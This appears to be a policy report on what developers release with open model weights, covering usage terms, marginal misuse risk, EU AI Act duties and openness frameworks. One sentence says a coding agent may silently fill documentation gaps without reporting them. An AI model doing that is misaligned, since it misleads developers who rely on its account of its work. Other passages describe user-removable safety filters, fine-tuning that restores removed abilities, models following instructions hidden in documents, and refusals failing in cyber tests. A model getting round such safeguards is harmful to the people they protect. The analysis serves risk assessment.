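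Hosting sites can also use a model's terms as a reason to remove it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, with staff publicly citing a section of the underlying project's licence. A host can do this without going to court. Removal makes a model harder to find but doesn't affect copies that people already have. In the Xi case, the published takedown request was partly redacted and its source was unclear, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the host was preventing harm or suppressing political satire.

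Hosts can't easily apply every developer's policy. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers when Klyman compared their rules. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. A host would have to enforce several sets of rules or apply the strictest rule in each category to everyone. Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built tools to enforce the individual policies. More standard wording would help hosts and save time for companies that use several models.

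Finally, an acceptable use policy can shift responsibility from the developer to the user. If a business accepts Meta's terms and its product harms someone through a banned use, Meta can point to the ban and to the business's promise to cover claims against Meta. This may be fair when the business chose the use and could have prevented the harm. Klyman objects that shifting responsibility makes much less sense when the user is a vulnerable person asking a model about self-harm, since that person needs protection. The promise to cover claims depends on a valid contract, so it is most useful against an identifiable company that accepted the terms and can pay.

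## What the extra material gives to malicious actors

Usage policies mainly affect people who intend to follow them. Others may use the same code, instructions and test results to defraud someone, break into computers or make sexual images of a person without consent. The extra material adds to the danger only if it helps these people do more than they could with the weights alone.

### Why the weights may carry nearly all the risk

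Once a developer has published a model's weights, publishing the rest adds almost no danger if three things are true:

- The model's dangerous abilities lie in its weights.
- People can rewrite any code that the developer withholds.
- Usage terms don't deter anyone who intends harm.

Two recent models from Moonshot support the first premise. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by giving its earlier model Kimi K3 much more training. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Better usage guidance for K3 could hardly have produced a gain of that size.

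People still need to run the weights properly to get this ability. A hacking agent uses tool calls to enter commands and read the results, so a chat template fault like the one Kimi K2 had on vLLM would severely impair it. Attackers therefore benefit from a correct template as much as other users do.

Outsiders can quickly write their own inference code for released weights, as programmers did when they had Mixtral running within hours. Training recipes take longer to reproduce, and outsiders needed about two months to match DeepSeek's result on the Qwen base model. Nobody can recover the training data in full from the weights.

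Seger and colleagues accept the third premise. They expect that people who intend serious harm won't worry much about breaching a licence.

The premises therefore support the argument well for inference code and usage terms, but they don't cover the data and methods that could make a model more dangerous than it was at release.

### How a recipe or a guide could add danger

Seger and colleagues write that publishing the best hyperparameters would make a released model more capable and "possibly dangerous", and that each additional component released makes the model easier to reproduce, modify and use.

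Hyperparameters can add to this danger only if someone trains the model further. According to Seger and colleagues, someone who has learned what a graduate course in machine learning teaches could fine-tune a model, though more experience would help when training becomes unstable or the computer runs out of memory. Working code and tested settings prevent many of these problems. But they don't supply the examples of dangerous behaviour the model would have to learn from, and Seger and colleagues say collecting those examples is one of the main difficulties.

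The settings save a criminal group little money, because it can easily afford the few short trial runs needed to find them on a mid-sized model. It might struggle to pay for those runs on a model with a trillion weights.

Ease of use is the stronger part of the argument. Far more people can follow a page of instructions than can write inference code, so a guide could increase the number of people able to misuse a model even if it didn't help experts. This concern applies more to ready-made programs and instructions for running the model than to hyperparameters, because a beginner is unlikely to train anything.

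### Which malicious actors save effort

| Actor | Assets that save the most effort | What still limits them | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled individuals | Running instructions, working code and the chat template | Hardware, and knowing how to use the output | Days, or nothing if someone sells a finished service |
| Skilled criminal groups | Training code, tested settings and specialised training data | Suitable data and the cost of computing | Days for code and settings, possibly months for data |
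| States | The full recipe and data for training a strong model | Chips and experienced staff | Little for states with strong AI labs, more for those without |

These estimates are judgements based on the earlier cases of rebuilding code and recipes, not measurements of malicious groups.

Most individuals lack the hardware to run the largest models, even with good documentation. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the size of K3.1 Pro's weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to four bits per number. Even the compressed version would fill 18 GPUs with 80GB of memory each. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives short commands for installing vLLM and starting the model, but someone with only a laptop couldn't use them to run it.

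A malicious actor who cannot run a large model could use a smaller one or pay a provider to run the large one. A provider can watch for abuse and close accounts, which can restore some of the control the developer gave up by publishing the weights. The person could also use a service that somebody else built for a harmful purpose, such as the websites that the San Francisco City Attorney sued in 2024. The operators of those websites needed technical skill, but their customers needed neither the weights nor a guide, so withholding a beginner's manual would not stop such customers.

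Skilled attackers depend less on the extra material. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation with traditional techniques. He also thinks attackers will avoid relying on closed models, because the models' owners monitor and block attackers, and that further training could make open models more useful for attacks than closed ones. If he is right, the most sensitive assets are those that help with this further training. Even if a skilled team can already break into any organisation, a model that lets it attack 50 in the time it used to spend on one would still do a lot of harm.

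States may benefit most from the extra material by using it to train their own models. Seger and colleagues listed states among the few actors with enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and a government can use another developer's recipe without downloading that developer's weights. Assessing only what the material adds for someone who already has the weights can miss this benefit.

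### Safety filters and safety in the weights

Developers can try to prevent misuse through training or with a safety filter, which is a separate program that checks a request before the model receives it, or the output before the user sees it. If the filter finds something forbidden, it blocks the request or the output. The filter does not change the model's weights.

Users can't avoid a model's safety filter when a company runs the model on its own computers, but if the company publishes the weights and the filter's code, anyone running the model can leave the filter out. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose safety filter was part of the published inference code. Users could run the model with other code that had no filter.

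The filter is still worth publishing, because a school that wants to keep obscene images off its computers can leave it on instead of building or buying one. It does not protect people from a malicious user who wants to make images of them, because that user can turn it off.

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or leave out training material that would teach it a dangerous skill. These choices are part of every copy of the weights, so a user can't avoid them by running the model in a different program. Fine-tuning can change how the model responds and can restore abilities that the developer removed, but it takes data, computing power and some expertise.

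Refusals can also fail without fine-tuning. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3. TechInformed reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The agencies compared K3 with closed US models whose safeguards they had switched off. The public versions of those models run with safeguards that ordinary customers cannot switch off.

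### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro by changing what the model learned. According to the company's account, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

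The company then used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to test the effect, with the software's normal defences on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. To solve a task, the model had to make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
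| K3.1 Pro as released, trained without it | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Training with the security material raised the score 57.2 points above K3's, and removing the material lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still very good at attacking software, probably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A much larger reduction might require making the model worse at programming too.

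According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Meeting that aim did not require removing enough capability to make the model harmless. By the company's own assessment, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

The removal also makes the discarded material sensitive. If Moonshot published its security exercises and the programs that mark them, a skilled group could train the released model further on them and might recover the missing 9.5 points. Seger and colleagues' warning about training material applies most clearly here. A developer can withhold this material and still make a fully open release, because such a release includes the data used to produce the published weights, and the discarded material wasn't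 used to produce them.

### Marginal risk applied to documentation

Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for analysing marginal risk, the added danger that NTIA also considered. They compared open models with technologies that existed before them. For documentation, the baseline has to include the weights as well. If H is the expected harm from misuse, W the weights and d a document, then

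marginal risk of d = H(W + d) − H(W)

The formula for added harm is the same as the earlier one for added value, with harm in place of benefit. H(W), the harm from releasing the weights alone, already accounts for the guides that other people will write and the help that a malicious user can get from a coding agent.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the framework's six steps. The table applies them to a developer's guide for beginners to an open image model.

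| Step | Applied to the guide |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A person who can't program wants to make sexual images of someone they know |
| Assess the existing risk | The weights are public, and websites offer the same thing without any setup |
| Assess the existing defences | Laws against such images, lawsuits, and removal by hosting sites |
| Find evidence of the added risk | How many more people succeed with the guide than with other instructions |
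| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | The same defences apply, but they may have more cases to deal with |
| State the uncertainties | How soon someone else would write an equally good guide, and how many people would give up before then |

The fourth step needs an experiment. Researchers could give two groups of beginners the same weights, computers and internet access, but give only one group the developer's guide. Both groups would attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as making consistent pictures of an invented character. The difference in success rates would be a rough estimate of how much the guide widens access.

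How much the extra material helps malicious actors can vary greatly with the document and the threat. A guide to running a language model adds almost nothing for a group that already runs one, but a collection of expert-written exercises on a rare and dangerous skill could add a great deal, because forum posts and coding agents may not be able to replace it.

### What is known about actual misuse

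Kapoor and Bommasani concluded in 2024 that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The effect of documentation is even harder to isolate, because anyone who uses a guide to misuse a model is also using the weights.

Evidence about what open models can do has improved since then. AISI tests models on specific hacking skills and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Import AI (2026) reported AISI's finding that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

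In the joint assessment, K3 did not take control of V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, in any of 41 tasks. The strongest models in the comparison averaged 20, according to TechInformed. Three months later, K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own test, so assessments of open models go out of date quickly.

Professional evaluators ran these tests, which measure ability. The tests can't show how many criminals use open models or whether those criminals needed instructions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes freely available open models as extremely useful for organising some offensive cyber tasks, but this is also a judgement about what the models can do.

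News of attacks doesn't show whether documentation helped the attackers. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October 2026. People can find such flaws with closed models too, and many of those who report them are defenders. To learn whether documentation mattered, investigators would have to identify the model used in an attack and work out how the attacker learned to use it.

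The San Francisco case is better evidence of harm, since the websites used open models and had real victims. But the operators had adapted the models and built a business around them, so the quality of the original developers' instructions may have made little difference.

### Withholding documentation as a safeguard

Withholding a document mostly delays malicious actors, and the length of the delay depends on the document. It may be hours or days for inference code and, judging by the attempts to repeat DeepSeek's work, a couple of months for a training recipe. A two-month delay is useful when open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, but it affects only people who want to train a model.

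Withholding a usage guide mainly delays people who are unwilling to spend long on setup, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and a guide would cut the setup time from 20 hours to two. Only 50 of them are willing to spend 20 hours, but 600, including those 50, are willing to spend two. If the developer withholds its guide and somebody else publishes an equally good one two weeks later, 550 people have to wait two weeks. If 55 of them lose interest for good, the other 495 are only delayed.

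During those two weeks, 10,000 lawful users each spend an extra 18 hours setting up the model without the guide. That is 180,000 hours in total, or about 3,300 for each of the 55 misusers who give up. Withholding the guide would not be worth the lost time if the misuse were spam, but it would be if even one of the 55 would otherwise have killed many people. However, it delays the 50 most determined people by at most 18 hours of work, and they are probably the most likely to attempt something that serious. Coding agents weaken the safeguard further by reducing the 20 hours for everyone.

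Withholding this material also harms small lawful users more than large ones. A large company can pay an engineer to work out the missing details, but a small charity or a university department may do without the model.

When a developer withholds test results, defenders lose more than attackers do. A hospital's security team can learn from Moonshot's figures that a downloadable model can exploit most of the recently disclosed flaws it was tested on, and can respond by installing security updates within days instead of months. Without the figures, the hospital would face the same attacks with less warning, while a skilled attacker could still download the model and test it.

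Published scores help attackers a little, since they show which model to choose. Moonshot's results, for example, show that DeepSeek's model scored higher than K3.1 Pro. But this saves a skilled group only a few days of testing.

A detailed account of how to trigger a fault in a model could remain useful to attackers for years. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually fix it and send out an update, and publishing the flaw encourages people to install the update. Seger and colleagues argue that this works less well for AI models, because flaws take longer to study, fixes are often difficult, and the developer can't make sure that everyone who built on the model adopts them.

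A general warning about a model's weakness has a better balance of benefit and risk than publishing the exact wording that triggers it. A bank that knows its model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a customer's document can stop the model from approving payments by itself, even if it doesn't know the wording. If the developer gives no warning, the bank may learn of the weakness only after someone has used it to steal money.

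Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more GPUs and can check software before they release it. These advantages depend on defenders using the models well, and many have little time to experiment. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain in October. Clear instructions for running a model may help an overworked security team more than an attacker who can choose when to strike and spend weeks preparing.

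## Deciding what to publish with the weights

A developer releasing model weights must meet legal requirements and may also want to call the model open source. The legal and open source rules don't require some of the material that users need most, so the developer also needs its own way to decide what to publish.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including by offering it as a free download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset typically takes about that many operations.

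The table lists the developer's main duties and whether the Act's open-source exemption removes each one. Most of the duties come from the European Commission's *Article 53*.

| Duty | Removed by the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes |
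| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

To qualify, the developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage. Models with "systemic risk" don't qualify. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

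Under the Commission's guidelines, usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also cover what another company needs to build the model into a product, such as instructions, tools and suitable settings. The guidelines don't mention chat templates, but a developer that withheld the template of a conversational model would have a weak claim to the exemption.

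The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research, or that require large companies to get separate permission, as Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL did. They do allow narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate to the risk, so a developer can have an acceptable-use policy and keep the exemption. However, a list as long as Meta's 44 forbidden uses would be harder to defend than a ban on one or two dangerous uses.

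A developer can also lose the exemption by requiring personal data for a download. The guidelines treat this as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security. A developer who collects email addresses to warn people about security faults should keep the exemption, but would lose it by adding them to a sales list. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

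Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They don't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, and the Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 53. The amendments do ban certain AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't require significant technical modification. A developer of an image model may therefore need more than a filter that users can avoid by running the weights with other code.

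Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Two definitions of openness

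The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in 2024. The definition aims to let people use, study, modify and share AI systems. It lists what people need in order to modify a system: the software used to prepare the dataset and train the system, the resulting weights, and all training data that the developer can legally share. The developer must also describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (quoted in InfoQ, 2024).

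Weights released alone under Apache 2.0 don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which reserves "Open Source weights" for weights released with the data information and code used to produce them. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list OLMo as compliant and Llama and Mixtral as non-compliant.

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, sort releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below.

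- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card, which describes the dataset.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model, as well as any test data that isn't already public.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints from during training.

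Every component except the datasets needs an open licence. White and colleagues count GPT-J as open, since it uses Apache 2.0, but not BLOOM, whose licence restricts how people can use the model.

| | EU exemption | Open Source Initiative | Framework, Class III | Framework, Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Not required if the usage information is sufficient | Required for an "Open Source model" | Not required | Required |
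| Training code | Not required | Required | Not required | Required |
| Training data | Public summary | All that the developer can legally share, with a description | Data card | The datasets |
| Documentation | Usage, capabilities and limitations | Description of the data | Model card, data card, technical report and test results | The same, with a research paper |
| Restrictions on use | Narrow safety terms | None | None | None |

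The largest disagreement is over data. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition by describing the records it can't share, but it would have to release them to reach Class I. The description is also hard to check, because the only sure way is to retrain the model. An auditor could afford to retrain a model like Puro-2B, at about $6,900, but not a very large one.

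Class III requires more documentation than the other definition but less code. A developer can meet it without publishing a tokenizer, which White and colleagues group with the supporting tools in Class II. But Class III does require the optimizer's final state, which far fewer users need than the tokenizer.

None of these rules specifically requires reference outputs for checking new code or the exact tokens that a template should produce. A developer can satisfy all the rules and still leave a provider unable to tell whether it is running the model correctly.

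### Release and access

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that publishing a component doesn't mean people can use it. They divide access into three parts. The last column of the table gives some practical responses.

| Part of access | What it covers | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Resourcing | Hardware, storage and running costs | Publish a tested compressed version and state how much memory it needs |
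| Technical usability | Interfaces, readable code, the skill required and licence terms | Add support to widely used software and choose a familiar licence |
| Utility | Languages, types of input, text length and the completeness of documentation | State which languages and text lengths the developer tested |

Resourcing matters because a model that is free to download can be expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision, with the longest input it accepts, takes 12 GPUs at about $25,000 each, or about $300,000 in total. A school may get more use from a closed model with a simple web page than from a model in Class I.

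Better access also helps malicious users, so Solaiman and colleagues list benefits and risks for each factor. They don't measure or rank these effects, and they acknowledge that the three parts overlap. Their framework can help a developer notice an obstacle, but the developer still has to decide whether removing it is worthwhile.

### A procedure for choosing

1. List the people the release is for and what they will try to do. A provider with thousands of customers needs different files from a student with one GPU.
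2. Ask what each of them couldn't rebuild or find elsewhere, and what going without it would cost them. Code that existing software already supplies adds nothing, while facts about the training often add a lot.
3. Estimate the cost of supplying each item. This includes writing it, keeping it up to date, revealing trade secrets and any legal exposure.
4. Check whether the item would let someone do harm that they couldn't do with the weights alone.
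5. Give the finished package to outsiders and see whether they can use it without help.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to a sum:

net value of an item = n·v − (w + u + s + l) − h

Here n is the number of users and v is the average value the item adds for each. The drawbacks are the work of writing (w) and upkeep (u), disclosure of trade secrets (s) and legal exposure (l), and h is the expected added harm. The numbers will be rough, but they can still show that a week spent on one file would be better spent on another.

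Users get most of the benefit, n·v, while the developer pays the costs in brackets. The developer may therefore withhold an item even when its total benefit exceeds those costs. Governments can change this by requiring the item or paying for it, as they do when they fund fully open models.

For the last step, the testers should start with an empty machine and only the public files, with no way to ask the developer's staff questions. They should try to run the model, reproduce one published score, hold a long conversation and complete a short fine-tuning run. The developer should record every point where a tester had to guess. If a gap would stop 30% of users, five testers have an 83% chance of finding it (1 − 0.7⁵).

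A coding agent can test the early drafts cheaply, but people should do the final test. The agent may fill gaps from what it knows about similar models without reporting them, so the developer needs to read its log as well as its result.

Buyers can run the same test before committing to a model, by giving an engineer a day with the published files and counting the questions that remain. Officials should also want to see the results, because a list of files doesn't show whether the files work. Developers classify their own models under the Model Openness Framework, and White and colleagues rely on the community to dispute false claims.

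### A small model with a standard design

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model with 3 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using an architecture that common software already supports. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total is

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³

The model is therefore probably general-purpose under the EU Act but far below the threshold for systemic risk, and the developer can use the exemption. At two bytes per weight, the model is 6GB, so many people can run it on a laptop.

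The developer expects 2,000 teams to build on the model. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Item | Value to users | Cost to the developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own inference code | $0, because existing software runs the model | $20,000 | Leave out |
| Chat template with test conversations | 2,000 × $25 = $50,000 | $1,000 | Publish |
| Model card with known faults, upstream models and a check for test contamination | 2,000 × $40 = $80,000 | $8,000 | Publish |
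| Optimizer and tested fine-tuning settings | 2,000 × $15 = $30,000 | $2,000 | Publish |
| Checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay | 20 × $500 = $10,000 | $500 | Publish |
| Full training data | 30 × $2,000 = $60,000 | $150,000, mostly for legal review | Publish a list of sources and a small sample |

The model card comes first because it contains facts that testing could not reveal. The decision on the training data is the least certain. The $60,000 includes only the benefit to research teams and leaves out people who might discover that the dataset contains their private information. A public funder might reasonably pay for the legal review.

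The risk of misuse hardly affects these decisions, because similar small models and guides to running them are already easy to find. Five students with laptops could finish the outsider test in an afternoon.

### A large model with a new architecture and tool use

Now suppose the model has a trillion weights, of which it uses 50 billion for each token, and a new kind of attention. The developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens and expects people to use it mainly for work that involves tool calls. The training took

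6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, so the Act presumes systemic risk and the exemption isn't available under any licence. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It also has to assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The developer already has to write a description of the model for downstream companies, so the only drawbacks of publishing it are any trade secrets it reveals and any legal risk it creates.

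Compressed to four bits per weight, the model takes up 500GB. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its size, so this one needs 600GB, or eight GPUs with 80GB each. Few people own such a machine, so most users will depend on a provider. The developer expects 40 providers and large companies to run the model, a number that is also invented for this example.

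| Item | What happens without it | Value to users | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference code for the new attention | One provider spends $60,000 writing it, and the delay costs all 40 $20,000 each | $860,000 | $40,000 |
| Reference outputs | Ten providers run a faulty version and lose $50,000 each | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Chat template and the software that reads and checks tool calls | Each of the 40 spends $15,000 on a replacement | $600,000 | $100,000 |
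| Fast custom kernels | Each of the 40 pays $30,000 more for computing | $1,200,000 | $50,000, plus $2 million in lost advantage over rivals |

Inference code is near the top of the list here, although it was worthless for the small model. The developer can keep its fast kernels private and publish a slow, readable version that shows providers the correct calculation. An official might count the $2 million differently, because much of the developer's loss would be a gain for its rivals and their customers.

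Reference outputs provide the most value for the effort they take. They should include long prompts and conversations with several tool calls, where faults in new attention code and templates are most likely to appear. The developer should also publish a test suite for providers and give a few providers early access, which can also serve as the outsider test.

Fine-tuning advice matters less at first because few teams can afford to train a model this large, although those few will badly want to avoid guessing wrong. The misuse check needs much more work than it does for the small model. If the developer removed dangerous exercises from the training, as Moonshot did, it should keep those exercises private but publish the scores that show defenders what the model can do.

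### Common failures

Documents can stop matching the files when different people update them. Mistral had to correct Mixtral's settings three days after announcing the model. White and colleagues define 17 components in their framework for making releases more complete, but then tell developers to match their files to 16. A short script can prevent many such errors by copying values such as the context length and recommended temperature from the settings files into the model card. The outsiders should test the exact files that the developer will upload, because a late correction can introduce a new fault.

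Changing a template without notice can also lead two companies with identical weights to get different answers, with no reason to suspect the template. Anyone who runs a model locally can keep the same weights for years, which Solaiman and colleagues count as an advantage over hosted services. But serving software may download the newest version of the small files each time it installs the model. The developer should number each version of the template, record what changed and keep the old versions available. It should also publish new expected tokens for the test conversations, so that users can tell which version they have.

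A common licensing mistake is to publish a model without a licence. White and colleagues cite research that found 64.67% of models on Hugging Face had none. They recommend listing the licence for each component, because a licence written for code may not suit weights or documents.

A policy that contradicts the licence is harder to fix after release, because people may already have downloaded the model under the more generous terms. A developer that wants to ban a use should therefore decide before release whether it intends to enforce the ban. If it does, the ban belongs in the licence, and the developer can't call the model open source. If it doesn't, the developer can keep Apache 2.0 and publish the same text as advice, without threatening to end the user's rights.
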